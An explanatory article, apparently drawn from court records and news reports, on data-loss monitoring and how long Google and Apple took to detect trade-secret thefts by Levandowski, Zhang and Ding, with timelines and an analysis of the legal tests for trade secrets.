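# Data-loss monitoring and trade-secret theft at Waymo, Apple and Google: how quickly the thefts were found

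## What data-loss monitoring records and how detection speed is measured

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software monitors data leaving a company's devices or network and logs, flags or blocks certain transfers. Large technology companies also keep other records of staff activity, such as which documents employees open, where they log in from and which doors they open with their badges. These records can help prove that an employee took trade secrets (roughly, valuable information that its owner takes care to keep secret), but they can help stop the theft only if somebody reads them in time.

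Three thefts in Silicon Valley show how much detection times can vary. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015. Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on Apple's autonomous-vehicle project, copied circuit schematics and other technical documents in April 2018. Linwei Ding, who wrote software for Google's AI data centres, uploaded more than 500 files about chips and computing clusters to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Company systems recorded all of this activity as it happened. Apple's staff read the records within days, but Google took about ten months to notice Levandowski's downloads and about nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads.

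### From a log entry to a response

A log is an automatic record of who accessed or moved what, and when. Before a log entry can lead to a response, a rule has to match it and send an alert to a person or team. Somebody then has to open the alert and judge whether the activity has an innocent explanation. If it does not, a person with the authority to suspend an account or question an employee has to decide to do so.

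The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Ding describes the early part of this chain at Google. The company gathered badge times, login records and IP addresses (which show roughly where a computer is connecting from) in one database, and automated tools and human analysts regularly assessed the data. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system would alert a security team.

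Detection can fail at any step after a transfer is logged. There may be no rule for the kind of transfer the employee used. An alert may go to a queue that nobody reads, or an analyst may close it because the engineer works on the project and has good reason to handle its files. Or the analyst may be worried, but a manager may prefer to wait. In each case, an investigator who opens the log a year later will find the same list of files and times.

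That later reading is a retrospective review, in which somebody goes through old logs after something else has raised suspicion. It works only if the company has kept the logs. Google's investigators could still trace uploads from May 2022 when they looked in December 2023, and Apple could compare Zhang's last days with two years of earlier activity.

DLP software can also block a transfer without waiting for a person to decide, but this interrupts legitimate work too. Engineers move confidential files all day, so companies tend to block only clear-cut cases and log the rest.

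### Where monitoring sits

One place to monitor is the document database or code repository where the files are stored. It keeps an access log of which account searched for, opened or downloaded which item. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018), describes how Apple's staff used such logs to establish that Zhang had run bulk searches and downloaded large numbers of pages. However, an access log doesn't record whether a downloaded file stayed on a work laptop or was moved to someone else's. Looking for forbidden access also doesn't help much when the thief has permission. Apple limited access to the project's databases to about 2,700 of its more than 135,000 employees, including Zhang.

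Software on the employee's device can record the next step, such as a copy to a USB stick, a print job or a wireless transfer to a nearby machine. It works only on devices that the company manages, and it cannot detect someone photographing the screen with a phone. Zhang used AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless transfer, to send files to a laptop that he identified as his wife's. The AirDrop entries that Proudfoot cites came from that laptop's event logs, which Apple's staff could read only because Zhang fetched the laptop and agreed to a search.

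A gateway between a company's network and the internet can log the destination and size of each transfer. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway cannot inspect the content unless the company decrypts it on the way through. It also misses data that never crosses the company's network, including AirDrop transfers, USB copies and uploads over a home connection that bypasses the company's systems. The U.S. Department of Justice says Google's DLP system "monitored and logged certain data transfers". That description doesn't specify how much the system covered, but prosecutors also say Google logged file transfers to platforms such as Google Drive and Dropbox.

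Cloud services keep their own logs, which usually let a company's security staff follow each share and download in accounts the company administers. When an employee moves a file to a personal account, security staff may record the upload but not what happens to the file afterward. Ding moved files from Google's network into a personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The FBI used a search warrant to get the contents of his personal accounts.

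### What makes an alert fire

Content-based rules may check a file for a word such as "confidential", a label the company attaches to sensitive documents, or a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's exact contents. A match is easy for a reviewer to understand, but a small change to a file produces a different fingerprint. Ding copied text from Google's source files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded the PDFs. Prosecutors wrote that this helped him "evade immediate detection" but did not explain how. A plausible reason is that a PDF made from a note has a different name and fingerprint from the original file. A rule that reads the text inside PDFs might still have caught the copying.

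Volume rules count files or bytes, regardless of content, and raise an alert above a set threshold. Disguising a document does not defeat them, but copying files slowly does. Ding's 500-odd files averaged about ten a week over the 346 days between his first and last uploads in that period. A threshold low enough to catch that would also produce many false positives, which are alerts raised by innocent activity, from engineers doing their jobs.

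A third approach compares activity with a baseline, the normal level for that employee or group. Zhang generated 3,390 rows of logged activity in one Apple database on 28 and 29 April 2018, compared with 1,484 rows in the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018, a daily increase of roughly 300 times. Almost any baseline rule would have flagged this, but Proudfoot's affidavit describes a comparison made after Zhang had resigned and mentions no earlier alert. Proudfoot wrote the affidavit to justify a criminal charge and left out facts he did not need for that, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no alert. Baselines work less well against a slow theft, because regular small uploads gradually become part of what is normal for that person. They are also less reliable for new employees, who have no history, and for people who have just changed projects and have good reason to read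 a lot of unfamiliar documents.

### Dates and delays

Detection delay is the time from the first known taking of data to the company's discovery of it. Several dates in a theft could count as the start or end of that period. The table lists them for an invented case.

| Date | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First taking | The earliest known copying of files for removal | 1 March: an engineer uploads design files to a personal cloud account |
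| First alert | The first automatic notice about the activity, if there is one | 15 March: a volume rule sends an alert to a queue that nobody reads |
| Trigger | The event that first makes the company look at the employee's activity | 1 September: a supplier mentions the engineer's new start-up |
| Log review | Somebody reads the employee's past activity | 8 September: an investigator finds the uploads |
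| Confrontation | The company questions the employee | 10 September: a company lawyer interviews the engineer |
| Referral or lawsuit | The company goes to the authorities or to court | 1 December: the company sues |

In this example the detection delay is 191 days, from 1 March to 8 September. A company that wanted to look good could truthfully say that its software flagged the uploads after 14 days, or that its investigators needed only a week once they had a reason to look. An outsider who knew only the date of the lawsuit would arrive at 275 days. Both of the company's figures leave out most of the delay, when an alert existed but nobody had read it.

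The Ding case shows the same spread with real dates. Google detected a batch of uploads from 2 December 2023 within six days, but it discovered the uploads that had begun on 21 May 2022 only on or about 29 December 2023, 587 days later. The definition above counts from the first upload rather than from the December batch, so the detection delay is 587 days.

A delay measured from the first known taking is a minimum, because earlier takings may have gone undiscovered. Court papers often omit the date of the first alert. The missing date may reflect one of two different failures, either that no rule matched or that an alert fired and nobody read it.

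### Trade secrets, reasonable measures and the two federal crimes

Whether a taking is a crime depends partly on what the company had done to protect the files. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Before 2016 the test referred to what "the public" knew. Congress narrowed this to people who could profit, so an owner can no longer rely on laypeople's ignorance of something that competitors know well.

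*23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, excludes an employee's own skills and talents from the definition. Facts that an employee memorised at work can be trade secrets, as can a novel compilation of public information. Prosecutors must prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but not that it was never disclosed.

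Monitoring matters in law as one of these "reasonable measures". When prosecutors charged Ding, they listed Google's DLP system and activity logs along with its guards, cameras, two-factor logins, access limits, employment agreements and training. Proudfoot's list for Apple covers access controls, signed agreements and secrecy training. Neither the statute nor the model instruction sets a deadline for an owner to notice a theft. Google took nineteen months to find Ding's first uploads, but the jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets, and the judge later upheld the theft convictions. So logging seems to count in a company's favour even when nobody reads the logs promptly, at least when the company has other protections too.

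The U.S. Code makes taking a trade secret a crime under two sections, *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and § 1832, theft of trade secrets. Their lists of forbidden acts are nearly identical and include copying, downloading and uploading. Theft under § 1832 requires intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intent or knowledge that this will injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum prison term is 10 years. Economic espionage under § 1831 requires intent or knowledge that the offence will benefit a foreign government, an organisation it substantially controls, or its agent. Prosecutors need not show injury to the owner, and the maximum is 15 years. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* presents the foreign connection as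 the only difference, which goes a little too far, since § 1832 has intent requirements that § 1831 lacks.

Ding argued before trial that § 1831 could not apply because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage* gave him some support, since it recommends that instruction where there is evidence of sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the text of the statute contains no such requirement, as Courthouse News reported. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction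 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge wrote that Ding had at most come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", in a passage that appears in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Rosen (2026), in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, put the eventual sentence at 11 months and 29 days.

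Google's logs were of little use in proving the espionage charges, because an upload record can show which files left, when, and for which account, but not whom the employee meant to benefit. To show intent, prosecutors relied on Ding's presentations to investors and his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but the judge found this evidence insufficient.

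## Waymo: Anthony Levandowski's 14,000 files and the ten months before they were noticed

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped found its self-driving car project. When he left in January 2016, he was running the team that built its LiDAR, a sensor that bounces laser beams off objects to map a car's surroundings in three dimensions. Uber bought his new self-driving truck company, Otto, that August for about $680 million. Google turned the car project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016, and two months later Waymo sued Uber and Otto over its trade secrets. Court papers also use the name Waymo for the project's earlier years.

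Google's records let an investigator date each step of the copying, but he looked at them only because staff kept leaving for Otto.

### How Levandowski copied the files

The middle column of the table follows Judge William Alsup's account in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff’s Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017). Alsup, who presided over the lawsuit, was deciding whether to restrict Uber's work before the trial, and he expected Waymo to prove most of these facts without contradiction. Most of the meetings in the right-hand column come from a list of questions that Waymo (2017) planned to ask Levandowski at trial, so they are one side's allegations.

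| Date | On Google's systems | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2015 | | Meets an Uber executive at Uber's headquarters |
| 3 December | Searches the intranet for "chauffeur svn login" and "chauffeur svn eee setup" | |
| 4 December | | Meets two more Uber staff for an hour |
| 11 December | Installs the software that the design server requires and downloads over 14,000 files (9.7 GB) | Meets four Uber staff for an hour |
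| 14 December | Attaches a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours | Moves the files to his personal laptop |
| 18 December | Reformats the work laptop with a new operating system | |
| 3 January 2016 | | Meets Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive |
| 4 and 11 January | Exports six documents from Google Drive to a personal device | |
| 15 January | | Forms the company that becomes Otto |
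| 27 January | | Resigns from Google without notice |

The project, known inside Google as Chauffeur, stored circuit-board drawings, schematics and other hardware designs on a server running Subversion (SVN), a program that keeps successive versions of a team's files. About 2 GB of what Levandowski took concerned LiDAR.

Levandowski was entitled to access the server, which accepted connections only from people on a list that Google regularly audited, and only through a program called TortoiseSVN. But it was unusual for him to use that access. Waymo's lawyers said that he had never installed the program before and had to look up how to do it.

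Google's software could log only the events in the middle column. Each could have an innocent explanation, because engineers install programs, download designs, plug in memory cards and reinstall operating systems. The sequence looks far more suspicious alongside the meetings at Uber, but Google did not know about those at the time.

Reformatting the laptop destroyed the evidence on it, but not the records that Google kept elsewhere. Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, used logs from the company's network to describe the download to the court. He also said that the download was easy to track because Levandowski had used a company laptop, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* (2017). Alsup did not explain how the record of the storage device survived. Perhaps the laptop had sent a record of the connection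 to a Google server before Levandowski wiped the machine.

When the U.S. Department of Justice charged Levandowski in 2019, it alleged that he had downloaded at least 20 files from Google Drive to his personal laptop between October 2015 and January 2016. The earliest with an exact date is a presentation about a laser design, from 19 November 2015, about three weeks before the largest known download on 11 December.

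### Resignations started the inquiry

Several people at Google knew part of what Levandowski was planning. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague, Pierre-Yves Droz, that it would be nice to start a self-driving car company and that Uber would be interested in buying the LiDAR team. On 5 January 2016 he told Droz that he planned to "replicate" the project's LiDAR at his new company.

He also discussed the start-up with more than 20 other colleagues, some in their regular one-to-one meetings at work. He admitted this to Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm that Uber and Otto hired before the purchase, and the firm recorded it in its *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016). Just before he resigned, about ten Google employees came to a meeting at his house, where he encouraged them to leave. A member of his team had sent the invitations to their work email addresses.

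The head of the LiDAR team had left without notice, and some of his colleagues knew why. That was a good time to check what he had recently downloaded. Nothing in Alsup's account of the facts suggests that anyone checked, or that Droz and the others shared what they knew with people who could have.

The delay may also have cost Google money. In its planned questions, Waymo put Google's payments to Levandowski in late 2015 and mid-2016 at about $120 million. Waymo's *Complaint* (2017) points out that Otto announced its sale to Uber shortly after he received the last payment. If Google had read the logs in January, it could at least have tried to withhold what it still owed him.

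In late July 2016 Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager who negotiated with suppliers, and Radu Raduta, a manufacturing engineer, also left for Otto. Both had dealt with LiDAR hardware. That month the project's chief executive, John Krafcik, emailed the head of human resources, "FYI – two people to Otto...need a plan...", according to Courthouse News, which quoted the email from the trial. Alsup found that the "abrupt exodus" made Waymo suspicious that summer and that it looked into how each person had left. Its lawyers started a forensic investigation, and Brown discovered the downloads "around October 2016".

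In Uber's less flattering account, Waymo's executives feared losing their lead in self-driving cars, investigated Levandowski's departure and came across the downloads in the process. The two sides disagreed about Waymo's motive for investigating, but both said the inquiry began with the resignations, and neither mentioned an automatic alert.

Internal emails narrow down the date of the discovery. Rosenblatt and Bergen (2017) reported in *Alarm didn't ring at Waymo before Uber was sued for theft* that an outside lawyer was already asking an engineer about Levandowski's visit to the server by 5 October 2016, 299 days after the big download. The count is 321 days from the presentation of 19 November, although it isn't clear when Google learned about that file.

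Brown also found that Kshirsagar had exported five documents from Google Drive and Raduta had exported three, shortly before they left. Kshirsagar swore that he had exported the documents for his job, had taken no copies with him and had used nothing from them at Otto or Uber. Levandowski gave no explanation and invoked his right against self-incrimination. No one could have told from the log entries alone whether Kshirsagar was telling the truth.

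### The misdirected email came later

Many accounts say Waymo investigated and found the downloads because a LiDAR component supplier had accidentally copied it on an email about Uber's designs. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, explicitly said that Google's investigation began after the email. An NPR story, KQED's *Google Spinoff Sues Uber, Saying Chief of Self-Driving-Car Effort Stole Secrets*, said the email had blown the former employees' cover.

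The email arrived on 13 December 2016, about ten weeks after the lawyer's exchange about the server. By then, Brown had already found the downloads, and Waymo had begun private arbitration against Levandowski in October. Fortune (2017) reported that the company accused him and another former executive of trying to recruit its employees.

Waymo's own announcement, *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), probably started the confusion. It describes the unexpected email and then moves straight to the downloads with the words "We found that". The opening of the complaint follows the same order. Neither passage states that the email led Waymo to the downloads, but most readers would assume it did. A later section of the complaint, under a heading about Waymo's "growing suspicion", begins with the sudden resignations.

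The email, with the subject line "OTTO FILES", was a chain among employees of Gorilla Circuits, a Waymo supplier. It went to an address for Uber at the supplier and, by mistake, to Waymo hardware engineer William Grossman. The attachment contained machine drawings of a circuit board. Grossman testified that "it looked like our board", so he took it to Waymo's lawyers, according to BuzzFeed News' *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Grilled In Self-Driving Car Suit*.

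Waymo's logs showed that Levandowski had copied the files, but a strong case against Uber also needed some sign that Waymo's designs had reached Uber's products. Waymo found that sign in the drawings, which it said showed a board closely resembling the one in its current LiDAR.

Waymo then looked for more evidence in public records. On 3 February 2017 it asked two Nevada agencies for documents about Otto, which had sent the state information about its self-driving vehicles. Six days later it had a submission in which Otto described an "in-house custom built" LiDAR with 64 lasers. Waymo believed that Uber had previously relied on a sensor bought from another company, so an in-house one after only a few months looked suspicious. Waymo sued on 23 February. Three weeks later, Uber told Nevada that any LiDAR on the vehicles Otto had tested there was "commercially available".

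Korosec (2017), in *A Stray Email Caused Google’s Waymo to Sue Uber and Otto*, may therefore have been right that the email caused the lawsuit, and BuzzFeed News also called the email the lawsuit's "spark". But the email did not expose the downloads.

The court found Waymo's evidence of the downloads stronger than its evidence that Uber had used the files. Alsup called the proof that Levandowski had taken them "compelling". He also wrote that some of Waymo's 121 claimed secrets were not secret, that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology and that the patent accusations in its motion were meritless. He ordered Uber to use its full authority to stop its staff from using the files and to have them returned by 31 May 2017. Two months before the trial date, Waymo was still looking for proof of use, and by January 2018 it had only eight alleged secrets left in the case, as Alsup noted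 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018).

### Did Waymo protect the files?

The October 2016 emails gave Uber an argument that the files were not trade secrets. The lawyer had questioned Sasha Zbrozek, the engineer who designed the server, and thought it "a little strange" that Levandowski had used it only once, in December 2015. Zbrozek replied that this "doesn't ring the alarm bells for me", since a senior manager might look at the files once in the "misguided dream" of contributing to the engineering, or to check on a component's progress. He also described the data as "low-value enough" that the company had considered storing it on somebody else's servers.

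Zbrozek later complained to the lawyers that their investigation had "a chilling effect on being a hardware engineer". "We all do full checkouts," he said. A full checkout copies the whole repository from the Subversion server to the user's computer. So although Waymo presented Levandowski's download as theft, Zbrozek considered such downloads an ordinary way to start work.

Uber used the emails to argue that Waymo had not taken reasonable measures to keep the files secret. At the trial, on 8 February 2018, Uber's lawyer Arturo Gonzalez asked Zbrozek whether anyone at Google had ever warned against keeping trade secrets on a server that copied everything to each employee's machine. Zbrozek agreed with Gonzalez that he didn't know whether anyone monitored logins or checkouts, but added that "nobody monitors when you get water from the fridge either".

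At an earlier hearing, in September 2017, Gonzalez told Alsup that Levandowski had got the 14,000 files inadvertently, because the server sent them when he logged on. That could explain why he took so many, but not why he then connected a storage device for eight hours and wiped the laptop four days later.

Waymo responded to the emails by saying that Uber "is trying to make something out of nothing". It could point to passwords, encrypted traffic, the audited list of users and the special software. In its planned questions for Levandowski, Waymo also cited security training, need-to-know access and its claim that it "monitored use and access" to its devices and networks. This last claim is compatible with what Zbrozek, who built the server, said. Google evidently recorded activity on the server, since Brown found it later, but Zbrozek knew of nobody who watched the records.

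At the trial, Zbrozek also retreated from his "low-value" assessment, testifying that the server "contains all the electronics we need for a self-driving car" and clearly had a lot of value. He said that he didn't know what a trade secret was, and that he hadn't told his boss the files were confidential because that was obvious. Uber suggested that Waymo had coached him, and revealed that a Waymo lawyer had told him the day before Waymo sued that Google wanted him to say everything on the server was confidential.

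His original view seems more reliable as evidence of what he thought, because he wrote it before there was a lawsuit to protect. It is much less useful for deciding whether the files were trade secrets. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Rosenblatt and Bergen that he doubted the emails would defeat Waymo's case, and that the files' low value would not excuse Uber for taking them. Waymo could also point to its access controls, even if its monitoring was poor. In May 2017 Alsup had found that the files likely contained at least some trade secrets, but he was deciding only on temporary relief. The companies settled before the jury reached a verdict.

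The emails also cast doubt on whether an alert would have helped. Suppose a rule had flagged the download in December 2015 and a security analyst had asked the server's designer about it. Ten months later, the designer told a lawyer who was already suspicious that the download didn't worry him. He might well have told the analyst the same, giving the analyst good grounds to close the alert. Full checkouts were too common for the number of files to stand out.

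However, Zbrozek also noted that using the server "clearly wasn't part of [Levandowski's] routine". Comparing Levandowski's activity with his own past behavior might have picked up the same oddity that the lawyer noticed. The emails that Rosenblatt and Bergen quoted discuss only the visit to the server. Zbrozek might have been less relaxed if he had also known about the storage device, the wiped laptop and the resignation.

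### What Waymo disclosed about its investigation

Most of what the public knows about Brown's work comes from Waymo, which chose what to reveal. Waymo's lawyers had commissioned the investigation, so the company could have kept it confidential. It gave up that protection to use Brown's findings in court, but refused to let the other side ask what the lawyers had told Brown.

Otto Trucking, a sister company of Otto and also a defendant, objected, and Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley largely agreed in August 2017. *Order re* (Corley, 2017) quoted Brown's testimony that he keeps nothing that "was not deemed explicitly relevant for what we are trying to prove". Waymo had then instructed him not to say what he was trying to prove, although the answer bore directly on whether he was biased and how thorough he had been. "Such selective disclosure is not fair," Corley wrote. She ordered Waymo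 to hand over its communications about the investigation of the three former employees, but refused to extend the order to its investigations of other staff.

Waymo had argued that the inquiry was pointless because nobody disputed the download. Corley replied that she knew of no ruling establishing that it had happened, and that if there were such a ruling, Waymo would not need Brown's evidence at all. Her criticism gives little reason to doubt that Levandowski took the files, since Uber did not deny it when opposing temporary relief, and evidence from his own laptop later supported it. The criticism matters more for what Google knew and when, because an investigator who keeps only what helps prove a theft would have little reason to keep an old alert that somebody had ignored.

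No public evidence shows that Google examined the laptop between Levandowski's resignation and the summer of 2016, though it may have. Another *Order re*, issued in September 2017 (Corley, 2017), mentions a separate "Security Investigation" in which Waymo's security team found people who knew about Levandowski's side businesses. Corley let Waymo keep that investigation confidential, and her order doesn't say when it took place.

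Google had earlier reasons to be wary of Levandowski. Waymo's lawyer David Perlson said the company worried about conflicts of interest when it discovered his involvement in two other start-ups, 510 Systems and Anthony's Robots, according to IEEE Spectrum. As far as the court records show, those worries did not lead anyone to monitor what he downloaded.

### What Uber's investigators learned in spring 2016

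Uber executives knew that Levandowski still had Google's files long before Google did. On 11 March 2016 he told executives there, including Kalanick, that he had found five disks of Google's confidential information at home. The disks came from a Drobo, a storage box that holds several drives, and contained source code, design files and engineering documents about self-driving cars. By Levandowski's account, one executive told him to preserve the disks, while Kalanick wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". He said he then took them to a commercial shredder in Oakland and watched them being destroyed.

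Uber and Otto had hired Stroz Friedberg that month to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept Google's information or breached their duties to Google. Its investigators interviewed him on 22 and 23 March. He admitted that he had Google files and described the disks. At 12:12 on the first day, while at the firm's office, he tried to empty the trash folder on his laptop. The investigators found that the folder was already empty.

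They could not confirm the shredding. Nobody at the facility recognised his photograph, and the manager found no receipt with his signature. There was a receipt for five disks, paid in cash, but it was dated 14 March and the signature was illegible.

The laptop contained far more than Levandowski had led the investigators to expect, including about 50,000 of his Google work emails. They wrote that it was "difficult to believe" he hadn't known the extent of what he had kept. System logs also showed that on 14 December 2015 he had moved about 24,000 files to the trash from a desktop folder named "chauffeur-svn". The name and date match the download from Google's server. The count is higher than 14,000, possibly because it includes folders and the extra copies that Subversion stores.

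Stroz's investigators thought this deletion could have been a good-faith attempt to clear Google's files off his laptop before he left. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say* reports testimony that made this harder to believe. Andy Crain, a forensic expert for Waymo, said Levandowski had first packed the files into a single bundle and copied it to at least two external devices, one of them a Drobo. Melanie Maugeri, who had managed digital forensics at Stroz, said she had not been told to look for transfers to external drives and would not have had time to. If Crain was right about the Drobo, the disks that Levandowski says he shredded may have held the December download.

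Stroz gave interim findings to Uber's outside lawyers in April, before Uber signed the agreement to buy Otto, and finished its report on 5 August. The interim findings included redacted interview notes and an oral account of what had happened to the disks. It isn't clear whether the lawyers heard about the "chauffeur-svn" folder before August. Even so, Uber's executives knew about the disks almost seven months before Brown's discovery.

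None of this reached Google. Stroz had promised Levandowski's lawyer it would limit what it shared, even with the lawyers for Uber and Otto. Bill Gurley, an Uber director who voted for the purchase, testified that he had not read the report and had been told it had "come back clean". That description was generous, although FreightWaves' *Judge postpones Waymo’s suit against Uber* noted that Stroz had found no evidence of Levandowski passing Google's data to Otto or anyone else.

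Waymo demanded the report soon after it sued. In June 2017 Corley ordered Uber to produce it, and Levandowski appealed. The appeal court dismissed his petition on 13 September, and Waymo then received so much material that Alsup postponed the trial. According to BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*, Uber said the report helped explain why 60 hours of inspecting its premises, code and computers had turned up no Google material. By then Uber had fired Levandowski.

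### Settlement, conviction and pardon

The trial began on 5 February 2018. Waymo and Uber settled on 9 February, and Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

A federal grand jury indicted Levandowski on 15 August 2019, and the court unsealed the charges on 26 August, according to *AV engineer charged with taking trade secrets from Google to Uber* (Symonds, 2019). He faced 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, 26 for individual files from the SVN server and seven for documents from Google Drive.

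In March 2020 Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to one count, as Courthouse News reported in *Former Waymo Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Company Trade Secrets*. The count concerned a Google Drive document that tracked the project's weekly progress, not the 14,000 files. He had downloaded the document on 11 January 2016. Stroz's investigators had found a copy on his laptop and established that he last opened it on 24 February, about a month after he left Google.

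Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison on 4 August 2020 but let him stay free because of the COVID-19 pandemic. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

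## Apple: Xiaolang Zhang's resignation and a log review the next day

Google examined Levandowski's activity months after he left. Apple began examining Xiaolang Zhang's activity the day after he announced his resignation, and a day later it had his confession and the laptop that held the files. A supervisor who disliked the way Zhang answered questions called in security, and Apple's staff then read the logs, so better alarms don't seem to explain why Apple acted sooner.

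Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 to work on its self-driving car project, known as Titan. He designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. Most of what the public knows about his last days there comes from Proudfoot's affidavit, which is based on interviews and on file listings, camera images and badge records that Apple gave the FBI. The affidavit is therefore largely Apple's account of its own response.

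| Date in 2018 | Zhang | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April | Takes two circuit boards and a server from a laboratory, by his own account | |
| 1–28 April | Takes paternity leave and travels to China with his family | |
| Saturday 28 April | Searches and downloads from project databases; visits the laboratories at night | Cameras and badge readers record the visit |
| Sunday 29 April | Downloads more documents and sends files to his wife's laptop | |
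| Monday 30 April | Sends more files to the laptop; resigns | Collects his devices, cuts off his access and escorts him out |
| Tuesday 1 May | Agrees in the evening to return for an interview | Reviews his network activity, badge records and camera footage |
| Wednesday 2 May | Admits taking data and hardware; hands over the laptop | Interviews him and keeps the laptop |
| Saturday 5 May | Formally leaves Apple | |

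### The resignation meeting

Zhang first told his supervisor that he was moving back to China to be closer to his mother, who was in poor health. That alone would have given Apple little reason to check his downloads, but later in the meeting he said he intended to work for XMotors, the American arm of the Chinese electric-car company Xiaopeng, or XPeng, which was also developing self-driving technology. The supervisor felt Zhang had been evasive and asked someone from Apple's New Product Security team to join them.

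Proudfoot gives both the new job and the evasiveness as reasons for the call, so it isn't clear whether either alone would have prompted it. *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, implies that Apple learned about XMotors only later. Proudfoot's order of events is probably right, because his account is more detailed and the press release summarises it.

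The supervisor also had an obvious team to tell about a vague worry, New Product Security. The Outline's *Leaked recording* describes a June 2017 staff briefing in which Apple's security director, David Rice, called the team "really a secrecy group" and said that Apple had created it because somebody spent three weeks not reporting that a prototype was in a bar. Some of Levandowski's colleagues at Google knew far more about his plans than Zhang's supervisor knew about Zhang's, but there is no sign that they told a comparable team.

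At the end of the meeting Zhang handed over two iPhones and a MacBook. Security staff immediately disabled his badge, network access and other accounts. This stopped him from taking anything more, but he had already sent the files to his wife's laptop.

The order of events makes it unlikely that anyone had acted on an automatic alert. Zhang still had full access on Monday, after a weekend of heavy downloading, and security joined the meeting only because the supervisor asked. The database team started reviewing his activity on Tuesday, at New Product Security's request. Proudfoot doesn't mention an alert, but that proves little by itself, since one could have been waiting in a queue with no visible effect.

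Another engineer's departure that month suggests that the quick log review depended heavily on Zhang's supervisor. Weibao Wang left the project on 16 April without saying where he was going, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Apple discovered his heavy use of the databases when it reviewed logs in May.

Two weeks before Zhang's downloads, Bloomberg's *Apple Warns Employees to Stop Leaking Information to Media* (2018) published a memo in which Apple told staff that leakers were "getting caught faster than ever". Apple said it had caught 29 in 2017, 12 of whom were arrested. However, the memo's main examples were leaks to the press, which Apple can learn about from the published story. It gets no such warning when an engineer quietly takes files to a competitor. Apple was sometimes slow to solve even press leaks, and its head of investigations told the 2017 briefing that one case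 had taken three years.

### How unusual the downloads were

On 1 May Apple's database team began reviewing Zhang's past network activity. The same day, a security lawyer began checking his movements around the campus and asked Apple Information Security to examine the devices he had returned.

Proudfoot gives figures for two confidential databases, which he calls A and B. The 300-fold rise was in B, which held technical documents for the car project. The daily rates and ratios below are calculated from his totals.

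| Database | Last days of April | Earlier activity | Daily rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 581 rows on 28 April | 610 rows in the previous month | 581 against about 20 | About 30 |
| B | 3,390 rows on 28 and 29 April | 1,484 rows from July 2017 to March 2018 | 1,695 against 5.4 | About 300 |

Each row is an entry in the log. One search or download might create several rows, so the figures don't show how many documents Zhang took.

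The ratio of 300 for database B somewhat overstates the contrast because it averages his earlier work over all 274 days of the period, including weekends. Counting only the 195 weekdays raises his earlier average to 7.6 rows a day and lowers the ratio to about 220. His earlier activity may also have been uneven, since an engineer might ignore a database for weeks and then spend an afternoon in it. But even if Zhang had done all nine months of earlier activity in two days, the weekend in April would still have been more than twice as busy.

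The figures for database A are less conclusive. Zhang generated 581 rows on one Saturday, slightly fewer than in the whole previous month. He could in principle have had a similar day during that month and done almost nothing on the others, so a rule that tolerated occasional bursts of work might not have flagged the Saturday. On Monday, when he resigned, he generated 28 rows, close to his usual daily rate, so a check of that day alone would have found nothing unusual in that database.

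Zhang's activity on the Saturday was unusual in its timing as well as its volume. He was on leave, and Apple's policy barred him from using the network, visiting the campus or removing property during leave. A rule that flagged database use by people on leave would not have needed a baseline. It would also have flagged new parents who looked up a document for a colleague, but Apple could have set it to ignore small amounts of activity.

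The subjects of the documents might have been another clue. The files Zhang downloaded from database B covered prototype requirements, including the battery system and the mounts for the drivetrain suspension. These seem not closely related to the work of an engineer who designed circuit boards for sensor data. Zhang later said he was interested in "platforms" and wanted to study the data on his own.

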